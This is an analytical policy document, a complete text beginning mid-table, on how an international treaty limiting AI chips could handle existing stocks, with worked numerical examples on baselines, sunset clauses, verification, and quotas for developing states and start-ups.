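| Only A must stay at 20% | 15 | 9.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Everyone must stay at 20% | 15 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both followers move closer to A if the cap binds only A, but the order and the lags stay the same if it binds everyone. The computing capacity at which the cap starts to apply therefore matters more to B than the size of the cap. With only 5% left for research, A would have 3.75 units, and B could overtake it until B also legally counted as a frontier developer.

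D could also keep buying chips under a rule that binds only frontier developers. Each doubling of its stock would shorten its lag by nearly five months. A chip limit would cap D's stock at its treaty allowance, while A kept its exempt stock and could still use it for research.

These results assume that methods keep improving as fast as before. If A's cutbacks slowed the annual gain from sixfold to threefold, D's lag under a cap on A alone would be 2.2 years, slightly longer than with no rule. B's lag would still fall to 0.4 years. A small follower that relies on methods the leaders discover might therefore gain nothing from their slowdown, while a strong one would gain a lot.

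Companies may also find ways around the rule. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic accounting method could not verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to evade it, though they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. One of the evasions that worries them most is research on computing capacity outside the company's own accounts. A leading company could do this by paying an exempt start-up to run experiments and then buying the results. To prevent this, lawmakers would need to count a start-up's research towards the cap of the company that funds it, which could make it harder for honest start-ups to raise money from large companies.

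Amodei's waiting period would help followers less than a research cap, because a leader could keep training with help from its older models during the wait. Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Amodei's version restricts using a new model to improve other frontier models, so a smaller company might be able to use a leader's new product immediately to improve its own weaker model, if the leader's terms allowed it.

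Amodei does want to preserve the current order between countries. The November plan combines domestic limits with strong controls on chip exports to China, a block on its remote access to data centres and a crackdown on distillation. American start-ups could gain on Anthropic under this plan, but the measures against China are meant to stop Chinese companies from doing the same.

### Larger companies with a smaller lead

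NPR's point about size can hold even if followers catch up technically. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of capacity that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. If the five largest American developers all made that change, they would move about 1.8 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents they used in December 2025 to serving customers, slightly more than OpenAI's total capacity at the time. They could lower prices and win customers while spending less on research, so a leader's market share could grow even as its technical lead shrank.

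This would help start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Those selling a model of their own would face cheaper competition.

### Start-ups that rent their chips

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only model developers, whereas California's failed S.B. 1047 would also have covered companies that provide computing capacity. Under a rule that binds only frontier developers, a cloud company could keep renting chips to start-ups. If leading developers that rent their chips needed fewer of them for research, they might let some contracts lapse, and the chips' owners would have more capacity to offer others.

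A chip limit with an exemption for owners would leave a start-up in a much weaker position. Suppose a start-up rents 5 of A's 75 exempt units. The start-up has no exemption of its own, and A can take the units back when the contract ends. It could buy chips only if the treaty gave it an allowance and it could find the money and a seller.

Even if A renews the contract, a 22% rent increase, like the one in the month to 7 September 2026, would cost a start-up with 1,000 H100s an extra $6.3 million a year.

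Two older studies explain why an owner might use this power. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that established technology companies have the means and the motive to use their market power. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* says that even OpenAI and Anthropic needed partnerships with cloud companies to get enough computing capacity. AI Now campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and these partnerships can also be seen more favourably because they helped two newcomers reach the frontier. A chip limit would probably make such partnerships rarer, because owners could not replace the capacity they gave up.

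## Calculations: partial baselines, discounted weights and sunset clauses

The wording of an exemption determines how much capacity an owner can replace and how much it must eventually give up. This section compares the main options using the four-party example, in which A, B, C and D hold 75, 15, 8 and 2 units. The results illustrate how the rules work, but they are not forecasts, because the holdings and limits are invented and the retirement rates are assumed.

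Suppose first that a treaty holds the world's stock at 100 units, exempts every existing chip and lets each owner replace its own. The shares then stay at 75%, 15%, 8% and 2% for as long as the treaty lasts.

Without the replacement right, the treaty divides permission to build replacements equally among the parties. Every party retires 20% of its chips each year, which comes to 20 units worldwide, so each party may build 5 units a year.

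| Year | A at the start | A retires | A may build | A at the end | D at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 65 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 65 | 13 | 5 | 57 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 57 | 11.4 | 5 | 50.6 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 10.1 | 5 | 45.5 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 45.5 | 9.1 | 5 | 41.4 | 17.5 |

After five years B has 21.7 units and C has 19.4. A's lead over D has shrunk from 73 units to 24.

A phase-out like this is more acceptable to an incumbent that plans only a few years ahead and to a latecomer that plans further ahead. In the earlier bargaining example, the smallest stocks the parties would accept were 55 units for A, 14 for B, 11 for C and 10 for D. If each party compares its minimum with its average stock over the years it plans for, A signs only if it plans no more than six years ahead, because its stock averages 55.7 units over the first six years but 53.2 over seven. D signs only if it plans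 at least six years ahead, because its stock averages 9.5 units over five years and 10.9 over six.

### A partial baseline of 70%

A partial baseline takes effect at once. A 70% baseline exempts 52.5 of A's 75 units, 10.5 of B's, 5.6 of C's and 1.4 of D's. That leaves 30 units without an exemption, of which 22.5 are A's. The outcome depends on how the treaty treats those 30 units.

| What happens to the other 30 units | A | B | C | D | Who refuses to sign |
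|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners scrap them | 52.5 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 | Everyone |
| The four parties share them equally | 60 | 18 | 13.1 | 8.9 | D |
| B, C and D share them equally | 52.5 | 20.5 | 15.6 | 11.4 | A |
| A buys them all at auction | 82.5 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 | B, C and D |

If the treaty exempts a fraction *f* of each stock and shares the rest equally, A holds 25 + 50*f* units and D holds 25 − 23*f*. A needs *f* to be at least 60%, and D needs it to be no more than about 65%. This range is narrow because A, which already has the most, also gets a quarter of the shared units. An unequal split is easier to agree on. With a 70% baseline, the four parties need 2.5, 3.5, 5.4 and 8.6 of the shared units, which adds up to 20 of the 30 available.

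Surprisingly, the auction leaves A with a larger share than a full exemption would. This matters because Plan A would auction its permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that under such a scheme the capital stays with a narrow group of owners and only the proceeds spread more widely.

Those proceeds could still win over the latecomers. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes spending permit revenue on AI infrastructure and audit capacity in emerging economies. In the example, B, C and D together are 17.5 units short of what they would accept. If A pays full value for 30 units, a little under 60% of the proceeds would cover the shortfall, provided the three would accept money instead of chips.

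A partial baseline makes less difference over time. Without replacement rights, and with 20% retirement and equal sharing, A would have 36.5 units after five years under a 70% baseline and 41.4 under a full one, a gap of about 5 units compared with 15 at the start.

### A discounted weight

With a discounted weight, existing chips count only partly toward a limit set for each party, rather than toward a fixed world total. Suppose each party may hold 30 units, new chips count in full and existing chips have a weight of 0.4.

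| Party | Existing stock | Counts as | Room for new chips | Total it may hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 30 | 0 | 75 |
| B | 15 | 6 | 24 | 39 |
| C | 8 | 3.2 | 26.8 | 34.8 |
| D | 2 | 0.8 | 29.2 | 31.2 |
| World | 100 | 40 | 80 | 180 |

A keeps all its chips but cannot buy more, while D may grow its stock fifteenfold if it can pay. If one unit equaled 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, D's 29.2 new units would cost about $180 billion at the mid-2025 price. The world's stock could also rise by 80%, so negotiators who think the present stock is dangerous would need a lower limit, and A would then lose chips on the treaty's first day.

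A weight of 0.4 has the same immediate effect as a partial baseline that exempts 60% of each stock and counts the other 40% in full against the same limit. The weight favours incumbents compared with a flat limit of 30, because it reduces A's counted stock by 45 units and D's by 1.2. A partial baseline favours latecomers only in comparison with a full exemption.

Partial baselines and discounted weights differ more as chips wear out, because a discount applies to particular chips and normally ends when they are retired, while a baseline isn't tied to particular chips. Suppose the weight stays at 0.4 and 20% of the remaining old chips are retired each year. A's permitted total is then 30 units plus 0.6 for each old unit still in service, which comes to 53 after three years and 42 after six. If the treaty let replacements inherit the discount, A could stay at 75 indefinitely.

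### A rising weight or a fixed date

Negotiators could also raise the weight on a schedule. If it rises by 0.1 a year, existing chips count in full after six years. The table compares this with two sunset clauses, one that ends the exemption on a single date and one that reduces it in equal yearly steps. It assumes that all of A's old chips still work.

| Years since the start | Weight | A's maximum, rising weight | A's maximum, fixed date | A's maximum, equal steps |
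|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 50 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 42.9 | 75 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 37.5 | 75 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 33.3 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The rising weight is much stricter than it sounds, because A's maximum is 30 divided by the weight. A has to give up 15 units in the first year and only 3.3 in the last. Over the six years, it gets about as much use of its chips as it would under a full exemption that ended after two years and eight months. For A's maximum to fall by the same amount each year, the weight would have to rise more slowly at first, to 0.44, 0.50, 0.57, 0.67, 0.80 and then 1.

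A would find the fixed date easiest to accept. By the same test as before, it would accept the rising weight only if it plans no more than four years ahead, equal steps if it plans up to six, and the fixed date if it plans up to ten. The drawback of the fixed date is that A must eventually give up 45 units at once, or about 9 million H100s on the scale used above.

If chips retire at 20% a year, the rising weight makes A give up fewer working chips than the table suggests. A would retire 15 units in the first year anyway, as many as the rule requires, and after that its retirements would exceed what the schedule requires. If scarcity keeps old chips in service, as the shortages of 2026 suggest it might, A has to scrap or sell hardware that still earns money.

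### Which assumption matters most

The retirement rate and the growth of the limit can stand in for each other. Return to the rule in which the treaty caps the world's stock, exempts existing chips and shares all additional capacity equally. If a fraction *r* of the old chips survives each year and the world limit grows by a factor *g*, A's share after *n* years is

25% + 50% × (*r* / *g*)ⁿ.

A limit that grows by 25% a year therefore reduces A's share exactly as fast as 20% annual retirement does under a fixed limit. The table gives A's share after five years.

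| Old chips retired each year | Fixed limit | Limit grows 10% a year | Limit grows 50% a year | Limit doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or owners may replace them | 75% | 56% | 32% | 27% |
| 10% | 55% | 43% | 29% | 26% |
| 20% | 41% | 35% | 27% | 26% |
| 30% | 33% | 30% | 26% | 25% |

Retirement strongly affects the result under a fixed limit, but hardly matters once the limit grows by 50% a year. That is much slower than the 3.3-fold yearly growth seen since 2022, at which A's share would fall to 40% in one year, even with a full replacement right.

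A's lead over D in units, however, is 73 × *r*ⁿ, whatever the growth rate. If A can replace its old chips, D stays 73 units behind permanently, though those units become a smaller share of the stock as it grows.

All these results assume that the parties share additional capacity equally, and this assumption matters more than either number. If they instead received it in proportion to what they already held, every figure in the table would be 75%. Sharing by population, covered in the next section, would give different results again. A treaty that specified the exemption in detail but left the division of new capacity to a committee would therefore leave the more important question undecided.

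*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Plan A scenario's rule that countries cap their total production of robots and computing capacity at fourfold annual growth. The American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents. The United States had roughly 14 million at the end of 2025, which would be about 0.3% of that cap.

The reviewer expects the robot caps to be the hardest part to negotiate, and sees no obvious point on which the United States and China could settle. Because China leads in robots, the reviewer expects Washington to object to caps based on the numbers each country already has. China would object to such caps on AI chips, where the United States leads. Each government's position on grandfathering is therefore likely to depend on whether it is ahead, rather than on principle.

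A growing limit is the easiest way to dilute an incumbent's share, but it makes the treaty less safe. At 50% growth a year, the world's stock of chips would be 7.6 times as large after five years, and all of it would be available if the treaty collapsed, which is the danger Forethought sees in Plan A. A growing limit is therefore a poor fit for a treaty whose members fear the chips themselves.

### Inflated baselines

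All the baseline calculations assume that A really has 75 units. If A declares 107, a 70% baseline exempts 75 and the reduction disappears. A party can cancel a baseline that exempts a fraction *f* of its declared stock by declaring 1/*f* times its true stock, which is 1.43 times for a 70% baseline.

Outside estimates might not expose an exaggeration of that size. The 90% intervals for shipments in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. Negotiators could not rely on existing reporting systems either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the computing thresholds in EU and US rules have depended on self-reported figures with no independent technical check. Ownership records also have gaps, so two parties could declare some of the same chips. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular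 company, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that about 3.4 million of these belong to a mix of small known firms and unknown owners outside China.

The European Union made a related mistake when it opened its carbon market in 2005. Governments used estimates to decide how many permits to issue at first and issued more than companies needed, and by 2007 the permit price had fallen almost to zero. The EU could correct this in the next trading period, but a chip treaty that based a permanent exemption on its first declarations would provide no similar opportunity to correct errors.

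Trade would make the problem of inflated declarations worse. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) distinguishes a cap from a credit scheme, which gives each company a baseline and sets no limit on the total. If companies earned credits for staying below their baselines, A could declare 107 units, hold 75 and sell credits for the 32 that never existed, allowing the buyers to build 32 real ones.

Physical inspection is the obvious remedy for inflated baselines, but inspectors would have to test the chips as well as count them. The MIRI draft treats a broken or surplus chip as functional until inspectors certify its destruction. That rule makes sense when owners want to hide hardware, but if exemptions were based on existing holdings, an owner could use broken chips to enlarge its exemption.

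A discounted weight is safer in this respect, because A gains nothing from a discount on chips it does not have. But A would gain from passing off new chips as old ones, since each would count as 0.4 toward its limit instead of 1. A registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, as Belfield proposes, could expose both frauds if it started well before the cut-off date. It would be much less useful for chips that had already changed hands several times.

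### Converting one chip into another

Even an honest declaration depends on how different chip types are converted to a common unit. The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed or by total processing performance, the US export-control score, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. Epoch AI says the choice rarely matters, because a chip usually runs about twice as fast when the numbers it works with are half as long.

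Some of the newest chips break that pattern. The cap calculations by Patel and colleagues imply that Nvidia's GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s by total processing performance, because it is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. By 16-bit speed, it counts as about 2.5. If A's 75 units were all GB300s measured by 16-bit speed, and the other parties had only H100s, switching to total processing performance would raise A's stock to 114 units and its share of the total from 75% to 82%.

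Such differences affect national comparisons too. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 would reduce the American advantage in computing to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. Counting electrical power instead would favour China, though Europe 2031 notes that gigawatts overstate China's share because Chinese chips do less work with the same electricity.

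Some chip designs do not fit any common measure well. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* explains that an operation on certain specialised chips does more work than one on a GPU, so adding up operations across both mixes different units. Measuring the speed of external memory would not solve this, since chips from Groq and Cerebras keep their memory on the processor.

Each party will want a high conversion ratio for the chips it has at the cut-off date and a low one for those it plans to buy. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios and error estimates and face liability for misreporting. For a treaty, it would be better still to agree on one formula before anyone declares a stock and use it for both the baseline and the limit. Parties would still argue over new designs, and under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto any change to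 the technical definitions.

### Pressure to extend a sunset

A sunset clause works only if the parties let it take effect. In the fixed-date example, a one-year extension is worth 45 units to A for that year, and A has six years to campaign for it. Under the rising weight, postponing the last step is worth only 3.3 units. A large step also gives companies a deadline to lobby against. The Diffusion Rule did this, though a change of president probably mattered more to its repeal.

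Latecomers would not always resist an extension. If the treaty limits each party to 30 units, D's allowance is the same whether or not A keeps its extra chips, so D might trade its consent for something else. If the treaty instead fixes the world total, every unit A keeps is one that the others cannot build, which would give them a direct reason to defend the sunset clause.

Under the MIRI draft, amendments need only the consensus of the Executive Council. If an exemption benefited only the United States or only China, the other could block an extension, but if it benefited both, they could extend it without anyone else's agreement. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, so a six-year sunset would fall due at the second conference. Setting the expiry date between conferences would make it less convenient for incumbents to reopen the question.

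Reducing A's exemption in smaller steps would also help. The draft requires parties to update their chip registers every 90 days, so the treaty could make a cut at each update. The loss of 45 units, spread over six years, comes to less than 2 units a quarter.

Saved allowances could delay a sunset without any vote. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes yearly allowances for consumer use of AI, rather than for chip stocks, and would let companies save or sell what they do not use. Suppose D has a yearly allowance of 30 units but holds 2, 10 and 20 in its first three years. It would save allowances for 28, 20 and 10 units, each good for one year, or 58 in total. If A bought them, it could keep its 45 extra units for another 15 months. A chip treaty should therefore let unused allowances expire.

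### Leaving before the exemption ends

An incumbent that fails to get an extension could leave the treaty. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, calls the breakdown of a deal a bigger and more underrated risk than covert projects.

Once a fixed-date sunset takes effect, staying in the treaty is worth 50 to A, with 30 for the units it may hold and 20 for the lower risk. If A leaves just before the sunset, it keeps 75 units unless the other parties take or disable them. A does better by leaving if it thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of keeping them.

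A rising weight removes this temptation much sooner. After one year A has 60 units left, so it would need an 83% chance of keeping them to make leaving worthwhile. After two years it has 50, and it would gain nothing by leaving even if it were certain to keep them all. This assumes that A cannot quickly replace what it gave up, which a state with its own chip factories might be able to do.

The MIRI draft is meant to make leaving pointless. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters in that time. If the other parties could enforce this, A would lose all 75 units by leaving and only 45 by staying. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the NPT. The largest holder of AI chips would probably be far harder to coerce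 than North Korea.

Latecomers may also leave the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the draft's precedents, made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships but allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty had no schedule for bringing Japan's quota closer to theirs.

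## Differentiated obligations for developing states and smaller firms

Environmental treaties often require less of countries that start behind. Under this principle, called common but differentiated responsibilities, all parties share an obligation, but its weight varies with their contribution to the problem and their means. C2ES's *Climate Trade and Equity* (2026) describes two ways climate and trade agreements apply such principles: lighter obligations and practical support. Under a chip limit, latecomers could ask for either.

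### Contribution or means

Governments first set out the principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The declaration gives developed countries a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. The UN climate convention of the same year refers only to "respective capabilities". Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, attributes the difference to states being more cautious when they negotiate a binding text.

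The dispute over past emissions continued until July 2025, when the International Court of Justice said in an advisory opinion that climate obligations should reflect historical and current emissions as well as present capabilities. Rajamani, who acted for Vanuatu in the case, welcomes this but finds no compelling evidence in the climate treaties that their parties had agreed to it. The opinion concerns environmental law, so latecomers could not rely on it in a dispute over chips unless a chip treaty adopted the principle.

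States also disagree about who belongs in which group. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets only for a fixed list of developed countries, and that list is now out of date. According to Business Standard's *Justice in climate cooperation*, the World Bank now classes 20 countries that were not on it as high-income, and China's emissions per head rose from 2.9 tonnes in 1995 to 8.4 in 2023. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the list and lets each state choose its own contribution. A chip limit could not work that way, because the quotas states chose for themselves would almost certainly add up to more than the world limit. Sorting states by chips and income per head, and repeating the calculation every few years, would be safer.

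### What a past contribution to AI could mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* sets out two common objections to charging countries for past emissions: some emitters did not know they were doing harm, and many are dead. Neither objection helps chip owners much, because they bought nearly all their chips after 2022 and the heads of several leading AI companies have warned publicly about AI's dangers.

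It is harder to say what harm chip owners have contributed to, because the catastrophe that a chip limit is meant to prevent has not happened, whereas past emissions have already warmed the planet. Negotiators could measure the computing each country has used, but if the world's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year until a freeze, all the computing done before the freeze would equal only about ten months of use at the frozen level. They could instead count the powerful models each country's companies have trained, since models outlast chips. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a report that applies the principle to AI's emissions, which is a simpler question but has little to do with the reasons for limiting chips.

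The choice between contribution and means affects how much each country pays. Suppose members pay $10 billion a year into a fund for latecomers. If they pay in proportion to the AI computing capacity supplied to them since 2022, the United States owes $7.2 billion. If they pay in proportion to national income, it owes roughly $2.5 billion, and rich countries with few chips pay much of the rest. The United States would therefore probably prefer payments based on income, as would a poor country that had recently built a large data centre.

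### Grace periods, floors and reserves

Suppose A holds 75 units of chips and has 5% of the four parties' combined population, B holds 15 units and has 18%, C holds 8 units and has 12%, and D holds 2 units and has 65%.

A grace period, like the one the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries, would let D keep adding chips for some years before its limit applied. If D doubled its stock every year while the others kept theirs constant, it would hold 32 units after four years and the world's stock would reach 130. Negotiators who consider 100 units the safe maximum would have to cap D's growth or make A give up chips as D added them. The delay would also help D little if it could not find anyone to sell it chips.

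A minimum allowance, or floor, works immediately. In the earlier bargaining example, A, B, C and D would accept no less than 55, 14, 11 and 10 units respectively. A floor of 11 units would raise C's allowance by 3 and D's by 9. If A gave up those 12 units, it would have 63 left, and all four would sign.

With nearly 200 states, the size of the floor matters a lot. A floor of 50,000 H100-equivalents per state, the same number as the Diffusion Rule's ceiling, would take up 9.5 million across 190 states, or almost half the world's stock at the end of 2025. A floor of 5,000 would take up about 5% of that stock. It would be generous for a country as small as the Maldives but would make almost no difference to India.

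Populous countries would gain more from a reserve based on population. Suppose the treaty allows 5 new units a year and divides them in proportion to how far each party falls short of its population share. B is 3 units short, C is 4 and D is 63, so D gets 4.5 of the 5 and C gets less than 0.3. An equal split among the three would give C about 1.7. A treaty could help both small and populous latecomers by combining a low floor with a reserve based on population.

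### Convergence on population shares

Gradual convergence goes further, by moving every party from its baseline to its share of the population. If *L* is the world limit and convergence takes *T* years, a party's quota in year *t* is

*L* × [(1 − *t*/*T*) × baseline share + (*t*/*T*) × population share].

The table applies this to a fixed limit of 100 units and a ten-year convergence.

| Party | Start | Year 2 | Year 5 (halfway) | Year 8 | Year 10 |
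|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 61 | 40 | 19 | 5 |
| B | 15 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 18 |
| C | 8 | 8.8 | 10 | 11.2 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 14.6 | 33.5 | 52.4 | 65 |

A small change in wording would slow this considerably. *Resource Sharing Models* gives a formula that the Global Commons Institute proposed for emissions in the early 1990s. It starts each year from the previous year's share instead of the original baseline. If the parties closed 10% of the remaining gap each year, A would still have 46 units after five years and 29 after ten, nearly six times its population share.

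C is the party most likely to object to the ten-year schedule. If the parties judge the schedule by their average quotas, as before, A signs if it plans no more than six years ahead, and D signs if it plans at least four years ahead. B is satisfied however far ahead it plans. C starts below its minimum of 11 units and gains only 0.4 units a year, so it would have to plan 22 years ahead to sign. Convergence does little for a middle power whose share of chips is already close to its share of people, but the floor of 11 units would satisfy C with little loss to the others.

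If the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 were divided equally by population, there would be about one H100-equivalent for every 400 people. The United States would get roughly 800,000, less than half of what OpenAI alone was using. China and India would each get around 3.5 million, which for China is about three times what its companies then held legally. Washington would therefore see a rule meant to help poor countries as a large transfer to its main rival.

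A stricter version would subtract past use from each party's quota, as some philosophers have proposed for emissions. If A did 75% of all computing before the freeze, it has already used more than a 5% share of all computing, past and future, up to year ten. Its quota for the decade would be negative, so it would not sign.

The moral case for equal shares is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have an interest in the heating, food and transport that cause emissions, not in emitting itself. Similarly, a clinic needs a reliable medical model more than a share of the chips that run it. This weakens the case for equal chip quotas, provided poorer countries can get the services some other way.

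### Whether latecomers could use their rights

By the halfway point, D could add 31.5 units to its stock, or about 6.3 million H100s if a unit is 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and uses 130 to 180 megawatts. To add that many chips within five years, D would need roughly $190 billion to $315 billion and 8 to 11 gigawatts of power.

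Many countries would start with almost no AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world.

In July 2026 the World Bank published a trade model that Lokshin used to test whether 85 countries could export computing. In it, buyers can train an AI model anywhere, but using one hosted far away costs more because of the delay. Buyers also pay a premium, in effect, when they distrust the country that hosts the chips.

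Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of computing and sells at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but cheap electricity gives them too small an advantage to offset much distrust. Distrust by buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, eliminates nearly all their exports. Lokshin concludes that exports depend more on institutional credibility, such as enforceable data rules and dependable power contracts, than on the price of power. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer but has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity, enough for 3,000 to 4,000 H100s at the power figures above.

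Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows that the model uses the author's own estimates for each country's data-centre capacity and for part of the index of grid reliability. The ranking of countries is therefore less certain than the finding that costs vary little between them, which follows mainly from the price of hardware.

Other work agrees that cheap power is not enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that data centres' competitiveness depends most on how quickly they can get power, and that energy costs and tax incentives are secondary. A second World Bank paper, *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), stresses the need for skilled workers and few regulatory obstacles. The outlook is better for some countries. Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment, and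 GZERO Media (2026) attributes Trinidad and Tobago's appeal partly to the fact that training centres can be built wherever power, land and internet connections are reliable.

Lokshin's result about distrust also concerns exports. A government that wants chips for its own hospitals and companies does not need to earn foreign buyers' trust, though it still needs finance, power and engineers. The model is good evidence that most latecomers would not make money by selling computing, but weaker evidence that they could not use a modest quota at home.

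### What a fund should pay for

Support of this kind could also make a treaty more attractive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats sharing AI resources as an incentive for states behind the frontier, and cites a suggestion that leading states might also favor sharing because it could expand their markets. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) finds that markets have spread some consumer AI widely, but that many places still need investment in the infrastructure to run it.

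Belfield describes two French proposals from before the 2025 Paris AI summit. One was a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, which would buy about 18,000 H100s at the mid-2025 price. The other was a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. If that meant 1% of the five largest cloud operators' spending on property and equipment, at the rate of the June quarter of 2026, it would raise about $7 billion a year, enough to buy about 230,000 H100s.

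Loan guarantees might achieve more per dollar than buying chips. Lokshin estimates that operators in developing countries who borrow locally pay 10 percentage points more for capital than large companies in rich countries. This adds about $0.29 to the cost of each GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. Closing the gap in capital costs would save a country running 50,000 chips around the clock about $127 million a year. Buying the chips outright would cost about $1.5 billion.

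Climate finance suggests that latecomers should not sign a chip treaty in return for a promised fund alone. Völkerrechtsblog's *Reassessing the Role of CBDR in the Paris Agreement Era* (2025) reports that developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year by 2030, but developed countries agreed to mobilise $300 billion a year by 2035. A chip treaty could make part of the incumbents' exemption conditional on payment, so that if a government fell behind on its payments, chip owners under it would lose exempt units until the government caught up.

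### Leasing unused rights

A country that cannot use its full quota could lease the unused part to another. Suppose D is entitled to 65 units at the end of convergence but can use only 12. If D leases the other 53 to A, whose own quota is 5, A may operate 58 units, more than half the world's stock. D would gain income from convergence but little additional computing.

Whether that is a bad outcome depends on the rent. If A paid a tenth of the chips' price each year, D would receive about $33 billion a year, or about $6 for each of its people, who make up 65% of the world's population. A poor government might reasonably prefer the money to data centres it could not run. But D earns nothing from a right that goes unused, so if only A can use it, A can offer far less. Competition from B, or a minimum rent written into the treaty, would help D.

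The treaty could also cap leasing back at, say, half of each party's unused quota, and keep leases short. A right to end the lease would not give D any hardware, so the lease could require A to hand over some of its chips when it expires. The chips would be old, but D would have more than it had before.

### Thresholds and reserved capacity for smaller firms

Within a country, the simplest concession to small companies is a threshold below which the limit does not apply. A large company could try to evade the limit by splitting into small ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses a related problem. It exempts sets of up to 16 H100s from monitoring, but forbids owners to break up clusters in order to qualify, and treats chips in different places as a single cluster if they work together over a network. Under that test, a subsidiary with its own name would gain nothing if its chips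 still ran as part of a larger system.

A start-up needs a much higher threshold, applied to companies rather than clusters. Suppose each company may hold 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million, outside the limit. A company with 100,000 could try to divide them among 100 subsidiaries, so regulators would have to count all companies under common control as one. Exempting every company's first 1,000 chips would also be better than exempting only companies with fewer than 1,000, because a start-up would then not lose its whole exemption when it reached the threshold. If a thousand start-ups used the full allowance, they would hold a million H100s, or 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and this would have to come out of everyone else's share.

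A reserved pool would set aside part of each year's new chips for companies below the threshold. If the world replaced 20% of a fixed stock of 20 million chips each year, a 5% reserve would supply 200,000 a year, enough for 200 start-ups to buy 1,000 each. Universities would want a share too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that narrowing the gap between industry and academia or start-ups may become important, but acknowledges that deciding who qualifies is difficult in any means-tested programme.

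Most AI developers would still rent computing capacity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) observes that building and maintaining their own data centres is impractical for most of them. A treaty or national law could therefore require owners of exempt chips to rent part of their capacity to unrelated companies. If the five largest hyperscalers had to offer 10% of theirs, they would have to make about 1.4 million H100-equivalents available. This rule alone would change very little, because OpenAI and Anthropic already rent about twice that much, a large part of it from the same owners.

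The duty would do more for start-ups if it capped how much of the capacity rented to any one tenant could count toward it. With a cap of 35,000 H100s, for example, the owners would need at least 40 tenants. Regulators would also have to set a maximum price and a minimum quality, since an owner could otherwise comply by offering its oldest chips at a rent nobody would pay.

### Inspecting more holders

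Spreading chips among more states would make an agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors order a country to consolidate its chips if it had too many sites to monitor. They think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents but are unsure about those with 1,000. By their figures, 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, their proposed ceiling, in about two and a half days. Allowing every state at least 5,000 chips would therefore give 190 governments the hardware to exceed that ceiling quickly if they expelled the inspectors.

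The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so the number of sites alone is not prohibitive. Responding in time when a state misuses chips it controls is harder, and more inspectors would not solve that problem.

Latecomers could instead receive guaranteed remote access to chips in a few monitored centres, much as Scher and colleagues propose for small owners whose chips have to move. Some sharing makes economic sense because the cost of training a model is the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it rises with use (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*). Population shares therefore make more sense for dividing the capacity that serves users than for dividing training capacity, since a shared centre could train models that no small quota could support.

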